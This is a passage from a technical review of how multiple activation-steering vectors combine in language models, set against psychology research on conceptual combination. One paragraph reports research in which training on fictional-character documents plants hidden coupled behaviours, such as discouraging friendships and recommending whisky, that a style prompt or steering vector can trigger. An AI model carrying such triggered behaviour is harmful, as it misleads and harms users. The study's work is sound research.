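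Gao and colleagues use unavoidable overlap to explain why the same vector works on some prompts but not others. For each prompt, they define an axis as the direction from the original activation to one that expresses the target concept. They split the steering vector into a part along this axis and a part at right angles to it. The axis and the directions around it form the "cylinder". They hypothesize that the part along the axis moves the output steadily towards the concept, while the other part can speed this up or hold it back, depending on its direction, and also makes the text less stable.

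The axis and the steering vector provably don't determine whether the sideways part will help. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis, and the same sideways part can help with one mixture and hinder with another.

The hypothesis was tested by steering Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat towards 100 concepts. In Gemma, gradually removing the sideways part made the concept appear only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed valid up to higher strengths. Prompts with similar axes did not respond at similar strengths (correlation −0.034). This matches the prediction, but it rules out only a simple relationship between a prompt's axis and its response. Other information about the prompt might still predict the response.

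All of these experiments used single vectors. When two vectors are applied together, most of the second would usually lie at right angles to the first concept's axis. If the hypothesis holds for pairs, the second vector could strengthen the first's effect on some prompts and weaken it on others, even though the cosine similarity between them stays the same.

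## How do people combine concepts?

Psychologists face a similar prediction problem. People understand phrases such as "pet fish" or "striped apple" without learning each one separately, so they must be able to work out what a phrase means from what they know about its parts. Since the early 1980s, experimenters have tested how well people's ratings of the parts predict their ratings of the combination.

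Much of this research starts from prototype theory, which Rosch and Mervis set out in 1975. A prototype is a summary of what the members of a category are usually like. For birds, it includes having feathers, flying and being light. The more closely something matches the prototype, the more typical it is, so a thrush is a more typical bird than an ostrich, although both are clearly birds. Membership in other categories is less clear. People disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit, and the same person may give different answers on different days.

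### The pet fish problem

Osherson and Smith (1981), in *On the adequacy of prototype theory as a theory of concepts*, challenged the theory to explain how prototypes combine. The obvious candidate was fuzzy logic, which gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Its simplest rule for "and" takes the lower of the two values:

membership in "A and B" = min(membership in A, membership in B)

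A guppy seems a poor example of a pet and a poor example of a fish, but it is a good example of a pet fish. Suppose it scores 0.4 as a pet and 0.3 as a fish. The minimum rule gives it 0.3 as a pet fish, and multiplying the scores gives 0.12. Both results are too low because neither rule can give a combination a higher score than its parts.

The rules do work in some cases. Hampton's *The combination of prototype concepts* describes a 1977 experiment in which Oden asked people to judge pairs of unrelated statements, such as "A penguin is a bird and a tomato is a fruit". A fuzzy-logic rule predicted the joint judgements from the separate ones. In "pet fish", however, both concepts describe the same animal, and each affects what people expect from the other. People think of pets as furry and living in homes, and of fish as scaly and living in the wild. A pet fish is scaly and lives in a home.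 A guppy matches that description better than it matches the prototype of a pet or of a fish.

The size of the guppy effect seems to depend on how much the two categories overlap (few pets are fish, for example). An object's separate membership scores don't measure this overlap. Two pairs of categories could therefore give an object the same separate scores but different joint scores, and no formula that uses only the separate scores could get both right.

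The guppy example was based on intuition, but experiments found a related effect, which psychologists call the conjunction effect. People rate a particular red apple as more typical of "red apple" than of "apple".

Osherson and Smith concluded that prototypes explain only typicality. They proposed that a separate core of defining features determines what belongs to a category, so the members of a combined category are the things that belong to both component categories.

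### Selective modification

Smith, Osherson and colleagues later developed a model of how prototypes might combine after all. *Combining Prototypes* (1988) treats the noun as a frame and the adjective as an instruction for changing it. The noun's prototype lists attributes, such as colour and shape. Each attribute has a weight for how well it distinguishes the category from others, and each of its possible values has "votes" for how strongly people associate that value with the noun.

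To find how typical an object is, the model counts the votes that the object shares with the prototype, then subtracts those that only the prototype has and those that only the object has. It multiplies the result for each attribute by that attribute's weight. This is their illustration for a red apple and the concept "apple":

| Attribute | Weight | Votes in "apple" | Votes in the red apple | Contribution |
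|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | Red 25, green 5 | Red 30 | 1 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 15 |
| Shape | 0.5 | Round 15, cylindrical 5 | Round 20 | 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) = 2.5 |
| Texture | 0.25 | Smooth 25, rough 5 | Smooth 30 | 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 3.75 |

The total is about 21. The word "red" then selects the prototype's colour attribute, moves all 30 colour votes to red, and raises the weight of colour, which the example doubles to 2. Colour now contributes 2 × (30 − 0 − 0) = 60, while shape and texture contribute the same as before, so the similarity rises to about 66. The weight rises because people now have to tell a red apple from a green one, rather than an apple from an orange.

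The same calculation for a brown apple gives these results:

| Object | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "red apple" | Similarity to "brown apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 21 | 66 | −114 |
| Brown apple | −54 | −114 | 66 |

The model reproduces the conjunction effect, since the red apple fits "red apple" better than "apple", and the brown apple fits "brown apple" better than "apple". It also explains why the effect is larger for unusual combinations. The adjective raises the brown apple's score by 120 points and the red apple's by only 45, because most of the votes in "apple" were already on red.

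Smith and colleagues tested the model by asking 60 students to list the properties of 15 fruits or 15 vegetables, and used the lists to set the votes and weights. Another 30 students rated how typical each item was of concepts such as "vegetable" and "red vegetable". The correlation between the predictions and the students' ratings averaged 0.88 for the four vegetable combinations. It was poor for "white fruit" and "long fruit", but few of the fruits were white or long, so there was little variation to predict. A second study used only red and round, and the average correlation for the combinations was 0.94. It was 0.81 in a third study, which mixed some vegetables in with the fruits and vice versa.

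These correlations somewhat overstate how well the parts predict the whole, because the researchers chose four of the model's settings, including how much the adjective raises an attribute's weight, to maximise the fit to the ratings. The best value for that setting ranged from 2.7 to 8.5 across the three studies. Property lists can show which attribute will change, but the researchers estimated the size of the change from people's ratings of the combinations.

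The model also assumes that a simple adjective changes only one attribute. *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (Medin and Shoben, 1988) reports a counterexample. People judge small spoons to be more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons to be more typical than small wooden ones. "Wooden" therefore seems to change the expected size as well as the material. Smith and colleagues reply that people may simply be remembering wooden spoons they have seen, in which case the result is weak evidence about how they combine concepts.

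Some adjectives are harder for the model to handle. A fake apple, for example, has the colour and shape of an apple but not its taste, texture or origin. An object halfway between a ball and a block seems a better example of a "round block" than of a "round ball", but the model would give it the same rating for both if the two nouns had similar numbers of shape votes. Smith and colleagues suggest that "round" might leave some of a block's shape votes on square.

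### Attribute inheritance

Selective modification suits adjectives, but many combinations join two nouns that both bring a full set of attributes. For these, Hampton developed a composite prototype model in 1987 and 1988, in which the combination inherits attributes from two parent concepts. It works as follows:

1. Pool all the attributes of both parents.
2. Keep any attribute that is necessary for either parent. If fish must have gills, so must pet fish.
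3. Give every other attribute an importance based on its importance for the two parents, such as the average, and drop those that score low.
4. Check the remaining attributes for conflicts. A necessary attribute always defeats one that is merely typical. If two typical attributes conflict, the choice depends on their importance, the context and how well each fits with the rest.

The table applies these steps to "pet fish", using invented importance ratings from 0 to 10 and dropping any average below 3.

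| Attribute | Pet | Fish | Average | Result for "pet fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has gills | 0 | 10 (necessary) | 5 | Kept as necessary |
| Breathes air | 8 | 0 | 4 | Vetoed, because it conflicts with having gills |
| Lives in a home | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | Kept |
| Lives in the wild | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | Removed, because it conflicts with living in a home |
| Is lovable | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | Dropped as unimportant |

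A combination of two concepts fails if their necessary attributes conflict. People asked to describe a fish that is also a bird may answer that no such creature is possible, because fish need gills and birds need lungs. To imagine one anyway, they have to give up one of those attributes.

The averages can give one parent concept more influence than the other. In most of the pairs that Hampton studied, one concept dominated. Whether people called an activity a "sport which is a game" depended more on how well it fitted "sport" than on how well it fitted "game", and the same was true of "games which are sports". The number of important attributes each concept had helped predict which one dominated, since a concept with more of them contributes more to the composite prototype. The number of things in each category didn't explain dominance.

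### Including too much

If people judge a combination by its similarity to a composite prototype, they may include things that belong to only one of the parts. Hampton tested this with phrases such as "sports which are also games", chosen because they seem to clearly require both descriptions to apply. People judged whether each activity in a list was a sport, whether it was a game, and whether it was both. Many called chess a game but not a sport, then accepted it as a sport which is a game. This pattern, called overextension, occurred in all seven pairs of categories, and more often than uncertainty about borderline cases could explain.

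An item's membership in the combination was usually close to the geometric mean of its two separate memberships (the square root of their product), so a high membership in one concept can compensate for a low membership in the other. Suppose chess scores 0.9 as a game and 0.4 as a sport, and people accept anything above 0.5. They would reject chess as a sport but accept it as a "sport which is a game", because the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The minimum rule would give 0.4 and exclude it.

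Overextension is weaker than the guppy effect. A geometric mean always lies between the two values, so it can never make something a better member of the combination than of both categories. In Hampton's experiments with phrases like these, people rarely accepted an item in the combination after rejecting it from both categories. He suggests that this may be due to his choice of categories, because sports and games overlap far more than pets and fish do.

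Noun compounds produce similar results. People said that a blackboard isn't furniture but is school furniture. They even agreed that school furniture is a type of furniture and that some school furniture isn't furniture. *Overextension in Verb Conjunctions* reports a very strong effect for combined verbs too. People extend categories further when a phrase includes a negation. Most people in one group accepted a desk lamp as a household appliance that is furniture, and most people in a separate group accepted it as a household appliance that is *not* furniture.

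These findings are evidence against Osherson and Smith's proposal that a core of defining features determines what belongs to a concept. If people consulted such a core, they shouldn't include chess in the combination after excluding it from sports.

### Reasoning about the combination

Combining lists of attributes still leaves out much of what people do. In an example from Murphy (1988), people expect an apartment dog to be smaller, quieter and better behaved than other dogs. They first have to realise that "apartment" describes where the dog lives. They then use what they know about apartments, neighbours and barking to adjust their other expectations of the dog.

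Even the first step can be hard to predict from the words. A hand wound is a wound to a hand, but a gun wound is a wound made by a gun. The roles reverse with "repair", as a hand repair is done by hand and a gun repair is done to a gun. An elephant tie could be a tie worn by a circus elephant or a tie with a picture of an elephant on it (Wisniewski and Gentner, 1991).

Smith and colleagues accept that people use general knowledge in this way, but suggest that people might first combine the prototypes quickly, then use that knowledge to refine the result more slowly. Springer and Murphy (1992) tested this order in *Feature Availability in Conceptual Combination* by asking people to verify two kinds of statement about phrases such as "peeled apples". "Peeled apples are round" is true because apples are round, while "peeled apples are white" is true only of the combination. If people begin with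 the separate concepts, they should verify "round" more easily. In three experiments they verified "white" more easily, even when the words appeared extremely rapidly.

This is good evidence against a model in which people finish examining each part before they interpret the phrase, but it doesn't rule out every model that starts from the parts. The adjective may make the changed attribute more prominent, as selective modification assumes, so that "white" is easier to verify once people have combined the concepts. People could also be remembering the colour of peeled apples they have seen.

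### Attributes that appear and disappear

An emergent attribute is one that people give to a combined concept but to neither of its parts, such as whiteness in a peeled apple. In *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts*, Hampton (1996) reviews several similarly designed experiments to find out how common such attributes are. Some people listed attributes for each part and for the combination, and others then rated every listed attribute for all three concepts.

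In his 1987 experiment with everyday categories, people rated 174 attributes for importance. Of the 37 that were unimportant for both of the concepts being combined, only three were important for the combination in both word orders: pet birds are small, pet birds live in cages, and sports that are games have spectators. Eleven were important in at least one word order.

Most of these attributes probably come from memory. People think of parakeets and remember that they live in cages. Hampton calls this extensional feedback and contrasts it with inventing attributes to resolve a conflict. For example, someone who imagines a pet skunk may decide that a vet has removed its ability to spray.

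Later experiments used less familiar or clashing combinations, which made memory less useful. The table compares their results, although their definitions of "emergent" differ.

| Combination | Attributes considered | Emergent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday categories, such as birds that are pets | 37 unimportant for both parts | 3 |
| Categories with an exclusion, such as vehicles which are not machines | 51 true of no member of the main category | 6 |
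| Clashing social groups, such as socialist stockbrokers | 63 false of both parts | 22 |
| Impossible objects, such as furniture that is a fruit | About 390 in people's descriptions | About 170 |

Although the percentages aren't comparable, emergent attributes are clearly rare when two everyday categories overlap and common when people have to explain how a combination could exist. The rates probably exaggerate how often attributes emerge in general, because people rated only attributes that someone had already listed, often while thinking about the combination itself. The count for impossible objects also comes from Hampton's own rough classification of descriptions by 19 people.

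Those descriptions varied a great deal. Asked to imagine a book that is also a lampshade, two people noticed that the lamp's heat could burn the book, but one expected it to catch fire and the other imagined it as fire-resistant. A theory might therefore predict that a combination will produce something new without predicting what.

Kunda, Miller and Claire studied this kind of reasoning in 1990 with surprising social combinations, such as a Harvard-educated carpenter. To explain the carpenter's career, people suggested that the person had dropped out, lost faith in the business world or wanted to make very fine furniture. None of these details is part of the usual picture of a Harvard graduate or a carpenter. Across four studies, ratings of the parts didn't fully predict ratings of the combinations, and people gave causal explanations most often for the combinations they found most surprising.

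In another experiment from 1990, by Hastie, Schroeder and Weber, people rated combinations such as "feminist bank teller", and each of the parts, on 15 scales such as warm to cold. A combination's rating counted as emergent if it was at least one step outside the range of the ratings for its parts. This happened in 33% of ratings for clashing pairs and 23% for pairs that fitted together.

Some of these ratings may not be emergent, because additive effects or chance can also put a combination outside the range of its parts. The difference between the two kinds of pair is more informative than either percentage, and people's spoken explanations support it. Some remembered a similar person, some applied a general rule about life, and others imagined how the person would cope.

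Combinations also lose attributes. In Hampton's experiment on clashing social groups, people adopted the point of view of one group, such as socialists, and judged a member who also belonged to the other, such as a socialist stockbroker. The combined person kept 11 of the 65 attributes that people considered true only of their adopted group, and 55 of the 80 they considered true only of the other group. People judging as socialists saw a socialist stockbroker as much like any other stockbroker, while people judging as stockbrokers saw him or her as much like any other socialist. The same two groups therefore combined very differently depending on the judge's point of view.

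### Do prototypes compose at all?

Del Pinal says a theory of concepts has to explain how people sort things into categories and how they understand an unlimited number of new phrases made from familiar words. Prototypes help explain the first ability, but some philosophers think they can't explain the second.

Fodor and Lepore defend this objection in *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996). They argue that people can form and understand endless new combinations of concepts only because concepts are compositional, meaning that the content of a whole comes from the content of its parts and the way they are put together. Prototypes aren't compositional, they say, so concepts can't be prototypes. In the standard example, someone could know what typical pets and typical fish are like without knowing what a typical pet fish is like.

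One reply comes from Kamp and Partee (1995), whose *Prototype theory and compositionality* returns to Osherson and Smith's original argument, which assumed that prototypes combine by fuzzy logic. According to Fodor and Lepore, Kamp and Partee think the objection is probably right, but that prototypes fail to compose only in relatively exotic cases, which would be difficult for any theory. Fodor and Lepore reject this defence.

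Another reply is that the pet fish problem refutes the minimum rule but not prototypes in general. The selective modification and composite prototype models combine attributes, and can make an object a better example of the combined concept than of the concepts that make it up. They are still compositional in a loose sense, because anyone with the two prototypes and the rule can construct the new prototype. Hampton notes that if two concepts had strict definitions, his model would give exactly the overlap between them, as classical logic requires.

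Emergent attributes are harder to explain by composition, though those that come from memory may not count against it. The psychologist Lance Rips proposed a "no peeking" principle, under which a theory of how people combine concepts can't rely on their knowledge of the actual things described. By that standard, the cage is a fact about pet birds that people have learned separately. But people work out the pet skunk's surgery for themselves, using knowledge of homes, smells and vets that is hard to fit into the concepts "pet" and "skunk".

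Whether prototypes compose therefore depends largely on how strictly one defines composition. The evidence is against it if the whole must follow from the parts alone. Prototypes can still compose if people may also use general knowledge, but predicting a combination then requires knowing what else people know and how they will use it. Osherson and Smith's separate core avoids the problem in theory, but it explains neither overextension nor what people expect a pet fish to be like.

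### When the parts predict the whole

The best-supported condition for predicting a combination from its parts is that the parts' attributes are compatible. Hampton describes a 1990 study in which Hampson asked people which behaviours were likely for someone with one personality trait, and for someone with two. For compatible traits, such as unsociable and unfriendly, judgements about the single traits correctly predicted 31 of 32 behaviours. For clashing traits, such as thorough and haphazard, only 16 of the 25 behaviours likely for at least one trait remained likely for the pair. None of the pairs produced an emergent behaviour, so a clash can remove attributes without creating new ones.

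Combinations are also easier to predict when the parts affect separate dimensions. Selective modification works well for "red vegetable" because colour can change while most other attributes stay the same. It works badly for "wooden spoon" because a spoon's material and size are correlated. How often such interactions occur may depend on the subject matter. Hampton (2009) found that people combined features additively when they classified artifacts, but interactively for biological kinds. That experiment concerned features of single categories, so it is only indirect evidence about combined concepts.

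Adding modifiers made prediction harder. When Smith and colleagues extended their model to phrases such as "very red vegetable", the average correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.90 to 0.73. With two adverbs, as in "very slightly red vegetable", it fell to 0.59. Part of this drop occurred because ratings for phrases with "slightly" were low for nearly every item, which left little variation to predict.

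Familiarity makes a combination easier for people to describe, but not necessarily easier to predict from its parts. Someone who has seen many pet birds already knows that they are often kept in cages, but an experimenter who has only ratings of "pet" and "bird" lacks that information. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, expects simple composition to fail wherever the contents of two concepts overlap or interact, which can happen in both familiar and unfamiliar phrases.

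The easiest case should be a new phrase with a compatible modifier. Jönsson and Hampton explain that selective modification predicts it will inherit all of the noun's usual attributes except the one the modifier changes. For example, a blue apple should still be round and have seeds. They found that people mostly reason this way, since attributes rated likely for a noun alone also tended to be rated likely for the modified noun. But people generally rated the attributes somewhat less likely when a modifier was added, and how much less depended on how typical the modifier was. Some people justified their lower ratings by saying they weren't sure the attribute still applied.

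## Does joint steering produce behaviour that neither vector produces alone?

No published experiment seems to have shown two steering vectors together producing an attribute of a combined concept that neither vector produces alone. The existing evidence is indirect and concerns what information language models contain about combined concepts, where they represent combined traits, and how they respond to other ways of merging two concepts.

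### Do models know about emergent attributes?

A model that has learned nothing about a combination beyond its parts is unlikely to show more under steering, so it makes sense to test ordinary prompts first. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, tested GPT-2 on 15 phrases from Murphy's 1988 experiments. People had rated one property of each phrase as more typical of the phrase than of its adjective or noun alone. For example, empty stores lose money, but stores in general and most empty things don't.

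In one of 15 comparisons, Lake and Murphy measured how likely GPT-2 was to continue with "lose money" after "Empty stores", "Stores", "Regular stores", "Crowded stores" and "Empty things". They counted a success if the original phrase, here "Empty stores", made the continuation most likely. GPT-2 succeeded on only 7 of the 15, and rated new saws as more likely to be rusty than ancient ones. Two of the successes may have come from repeated words, as in "Russian novels are written in Russian".

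GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters, and later models do better. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, built a dataset called CCPT from written comparisons, such as "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick". Annotators labelled the properties of each phrase as emergent, component or cancelled. Component properties come from one of the concepts, while cancelled properties belong to the noun but not to the phrase, such as crispness for a rotten apple. The dataset has 2,501 emergent, 1,613 cancelled and 8,201 component properties. Most of the phrases are unfamiliar, since their words occur together in books about half as often as chance would predict, so a model can't rely much on having seen them before.

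Two of the tasks ask a model to write something. It either names an emergent or cancelled property of a phrase, or completes a phrase so that it has a given emergent property. GPT-4o then rates how well the property fits the phrase and each of the two concepts, from 0 to 1, and the score is

emergence = fit to the phrase − the higher of its fits to the two concepts

Negative results count as 0. The cancellation score is the same difference with the sign reversed. These are the scores for six models without any special prompting, multiplied by 100:

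| Task | Range across models | Students | Dataset's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an emergent property | 40.2–43.6 | 49.2 | 58.4 |
| Name a cancelled property | 50.3–68.4 | 58.6 | 69.5 |
| Complete a phrase with an emergent property | 20.4–32.6 | 38.0 | 59.9 |

The models clearly have some ability to handle combinations, but they do worse on emergent properties than on cancelled ones. They usually name a property that fits the phrase well but often fits one of the concepts alone, such as "delicious" for the apple on a toothpick. The students' scores are only a rough guide to human ability, because there were five students and the researchers reported the best result when several did the same test. The six models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

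The emergence score is less strict than the criterion for steering, which compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. If a property fits each concept at 0.3 and the phrase at 0.6, it gets an emergence score of 0.3, even though the two concepts' contributions could simply have added up to 0.6.

In a third task, GPT-4o had to classify properties as emergent, component, cancelled or unrelated, with equal numbers of each. It recognised 90% of the emergent properties but also labelled 60% of the component properties as emergent, and fewer than half of its "emergent" labels were right. Its overall accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 81% for people.

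*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) asks a model to invent a blend of two concepts and label where each property comes from. Because the model is grading its own combination, its labels call for caution. The result is a genuine blend, rather than a concatenation, only if both concepts contribute to at least one property and at least one other property is true of neither. Similarly, a steered reply that is angry in one sentence and legalistic in the next could score well on both traits without combining them.

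Even perfect scores on these tasks wouldn't show that adding steering vectors works. In a prompt, "empty" and "stores" are separate tokens in a fixed order, and attention can relate them. Steering at a single layer adds both vectors to the same activation, usually at every token, so later layers have to recover the combination from their sum.

### Do joint traits have their own directions?

One way to check whether a sum of steering vectors could reach a combined concept is to find that concept's direction separately. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* does this for pairs of personality traits. The traits are Carl Jung's eight cognitive functions, such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition. Jung's theory is controversial among psychologists, but the experiment only requires eight traits that a questionnaire can score.

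A large model wrote self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters. Three smaller models then played the characters and filled in the questionnaire, which gave each character a score for each function. For a single function, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters, had the model answer five open-ended questions as each one, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. For a pair of functions, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and repeated the procedure. This gave a joint direction, u₁₂, without adding any vectors.

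They then looked for the weighted sum of the two single-function directions, u₁ and u₂, that comes closest to it:

u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

The residual r is the part of the joint direction that lies outside the plane spanned by u₁ and u₂. No weighted sum of u₁ and u₂ can reproduce r, so if r is large, every such sum misses a large part of the joint direction.

The joint direction has length 1, so the length of r ranges from 0 to 1. The square of that length is the share of the joint direction's squared length that the single directions don't explain. The table gives averages over 12 pairs of functions, and the last column is calculated from each pair's residual.

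| Model | Residual from the matching functions | Residual from unrelated functions | Share unexplained by the matching functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.77 | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.77 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 7% |

For a random vector, the residual is 1.00. The two matching functions therefore explain most of a typical joint direction, and much more than unrelated functions do. The unexplained share varies a lot between pairs. In Llama, it was 6% for introverted intuition with extroverted thinking, and 42% for introverted sensing with extroverted intuition. Gemma's low average doesn't necessarily mean that its traits combine better, because its unrelated functions also leave small residuals, which suggests that all its function directions are fairly similar. In half of Gemma's pairs, one function also accounts for nearly all of the explained share.

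At least two things other than an emergent effect of the combination could produce the residual. The first is noise. Each direction comes from only 20 characters, who differ in many ways besides the two functions, so some residual would appear even if the true joint direction were an exact sum. Comparing two joint directions made from different sets of characters would show how much of the residual is noise.

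Second, the target characters are ranked by the sum of their two scores. A character with scores of 95 and 65 ranks level with one who scores 80 on both, so the highest-ranked characters need not be strong in both functions. Ranking by a sum also means that, if activations changed linearly with the scores, the joint direction should lie close to the plane anyway. Ranking characters by the lower of their two scores would be a better way to find what is special about having both.

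The behavioural evidence is more limited. The researchers steered with only one of the joint directions, the one for introverted thinking and extroverted intuition in Llama, and it changed both scores. They didn't steer with the best-fitting sum of the two separate vectors, so the 14% of the joint direction that the sum leaves out might have a large effect on behaviour or none. Even an exact sum could produce new behaviour, because the later layers are non-linear.

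### Regions instead of directions

Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount. A conceptor, which Herbert Jaeger devised for controlling recurrent neural networks, instead describes a concept as a soft-edged region of activation space. It is a matrix C that mostly preserves the directions in which the concept's examples have large activations and shrinks the rest:

C = R(R + I/k²)⁻¹

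R measures how large the examples' activations are in each direction and how they vary together, I is the identity matrix, and k is the aperture. If the examples have an average squared size of s along one of R's main directions, the conceptor keeps a fraction s/(s + 1/k²) of any activation along it, so a larger aperture keeps more. To steer, researchers replace the activation h with βCh, where β is the strength, or with a mixture of βCh and h.

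Conceptors can be combined with operations modelled on logic. The AND of two conceptors is

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

When the two matrices have the same main directions, the formula applies to each direction separately. If A keeps a fraction p and B keeps a fraction q, their AND keeps 1/(1/p + 1/q − 1). Here is an invented example with three directions, next to the push from adding two steering vectors, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1):

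| Direction | Kept by A | Kept by B | Kept by A AND B | Push from adding vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by A only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Used by B only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Used by both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 2 |

Addition pushes along every direction that either concept uses, while AND keeps only the directions they share. AND never keeps more of a direction than either conceptor does alone, so it can't supply an emergent attribute, which is one that neither concept has. The fuzzy-logic rules for "pet fish" failed because of the same restriction. Later layers could still produce new behaviour from the result of AND.

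*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) compared AND with addition on three tasks that each combine two simple functions. For example, combining antonyms with translation into French should turn "hot" into "froid", the French for "cold". In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the AND of two conceptors was more accurate than the average of two steering vectors on all three tasks. On the French antonym task, the AND was also more accurate than a steering vector made from examples of the combined task.

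This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of AND, because conceptors also did better on single functions, which could explain much of their advantage when combined. They gave the right antonym 52% of the time, compared with 21% for a steering vector and 31% for an improved version.

The French antonym task is nevertheless close to a test of emergence. "Froid" is neither the translation of "hot" nor its English antonym, so neither function alone should produce it often. But each could make it somewhat more likely, the translation function by favouring French words and the antonym function by favouring words for cold. To show emergence, we would need to know how accurate each function is alone on the combined task, which Postmus and Abreu don't report.

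A newer experiment does include the single-concept conditions. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B on 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of concepts. Each question had one answer that fitted both concepts, one that fitted only the first, one that fitted only the second, and one that was neutral. They also measured how much the two concepts' regions overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for identical. The overlap was about 0.19 for political leaning and sentiment, and about 0.50 for views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights.

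They conclude that AND is more meaningful when the regions overlap. The geometry supports this, because AND keeps little if two concepts share few directions. The behavioural results are less clear. AND raised the probability of the answer that fitted both concepts by almost the same amount for the low-overlap pair (from 0.26 to 0.32) as for the high-overlap pair (from 0.29 to 0.34). However, the model didn't choose that answer any more often for the low-overlap pair, which favours their conclusion.

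If they are right, AND suits pairs that overlap, because it uses what the two concepts share, while addition suits pairs that don't, because overlap makes added vectors strengthen or weaken one another. But the experiment doesn't compare the two methods on these pairs. It also can't show emergence, because an answer that expresses both concepts contains only what the two were meant to produce. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also used the best settings for each condition, so the single conceptors and their AND may have differed in strength.

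### Which concept modifies which?

A houseboat is a boat that people live on, and a boathouse is a building for boats. The two words contain the same concepts in different roles. Addition can't express the difference, because

h + a + b = h + b + a

Adding a house vector and a boat vector at the same layer with fixed strengths gives the later layers the same activation whichever concept is meant to come first. The model may write about houseboats, boathouses or both, but the experimenter can't specify which. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), which uses summed vectors as a baseline, notes that the sum doesn't depend on order. Conceptors have the same limitation, since A AND B is the same matrix as B AND A.

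The problem affects traits as well as nouns. Someone who adds a kindness vector and a deception vector might want a white lie that spares a person's feelings, or false kindness that wins a victim's trust. These behaviours are very different, but at equal strengths the vector sum is the same for both. Most steering experiments have used pairs such as "warm and concise", for which the order makes no difference.

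Lake and Murphy raise a related objection to adding word vectors. An ocean view is a view of the ocean, an ocean wave is part of the ocean, and an ocean book is about the ocean. They find it hard to see how adding the same ocean vector could produce all three relations. This objection is weaker than the one about order, because a non-linear network could in principle work out the relation from the noun, much as people do, but it couldn't recover an order that the sum doesn't contain.

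Single vectors may also lack information about one-way relations between concepts, such as "is defined in terms of". *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports that vectors for mathematical concepts capture only relations that are the same in both directions.

The workarounds all add something to the plain sum. An experimenter could make separate vectors for "boat as the main noun" and "boat as the modifier", but this doubles the number of vectors and assumes that the model represents the roles separately. Giving one concept a higher strength might make it the main one, but then strength would control both role and intensity. Adding the vectors at different layers makes order matter, but the earlier one may not act as the modifier. The simplest solution is to state the roles in the prompt, though this defeats part of the purpose of steering.

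### Does any experiment meet the criterion?

None of these experiments reports a measure of the combined concept that stays near its baseline with each vector alone and changes with both.

No study appears to have chosen an attribute typical of a combination of traits and compared its score under joint steering with its score under each vector alone. The closest is Feng and colleagues' test of the inventive and nervous vectors, which had additive effects on the score for carelessness, a trait that neither vector targeted. They chose carelessness because its vector overlapped with the nervous one, not because inventive, nervous people are typically careless.

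Other experiments on stacked vectors, such as Subbiah and colleagues' style vectors and Zeng and colleagues' destructive pairs, show only losses from interference. These losses aren't good evidence of cancelled attributes either. Peeling an apple removes its redness but leaves its other properties intact, whereas a steered model can lose a trait because the total push is too strong, which may also damage the rest of the text. To show cancellation, an experiment would have to remove one attribute while keeping the text coherent and related attributes intact.

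Single-vector controls are especially important because a vector can have side effects that its name doesn't suggest. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training, the model showed neither behaviour. But when the researchers prompted it only to explain things like a rubber duck, 45% of its replies to test questions discouraged friendships, compared with none from a model that hadn't seen the documents. They report that steering can bring out the second behaviour too.

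Suppose someone combined a rubber-duck vector from that model with a warmth vector, and the replies began to criticise the user's friends. The rubber-duck vector alone could have caused the criticism, even though it would look like emergence. Such links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Further training on the rubber-duck style alone then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of test replies, although no document described both that style and recommending whisky.

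A proper test could use Murphy's phrases and the CCPT dataset, which supply emergent properties that researchers chose before anyone steered a model. An experimenter could make one vector for emptiness and one for stores, then measure the log-odds of "lose money" with neither vector, with each alone and with both. A fifth condition would put "empty stores" in the prompt of the unsteered model. If the prompt raised the log-odds well above what the two words do separately, but the two vectors together only matched the sum of their separate effects, this would show that the model associates the phrase with the emergent property but that adding the vectors failed to evoke it.

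## Can a failed combination be predicted in advance?

Twenty steering vectors make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and each combination needs its own strengths. Zeng and colleagues spent 9.6 hours on one high-end GPU testing a typical single vector in Qwen3-8B at 30 settings (five layers and six strengths), or about 19 minutes per setting. At that rate, trying five strengths of each vector at one layer would take about 1,500 hours for the pairs and more than five years for the triples. Fitting pairwise terms to a sample of combinations takes less compute, but still requires testing every combination in the sample.

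A forecast would take less work if it used only what researchers can measure before they combine the vectors. To be useful, it has to be more accurate than guessing the most common outcome for every combination.

### Traits the model already shows

The forecast that takes the least work uses no steering vectors. Zeng and colleagues' screen collects a model's unsteered replies to 20 to 40 prompts per trait, and a judge scores them from 0 to 100. The screen labels a trait natural if the average score is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to write examples of it, and steerable otherwise.

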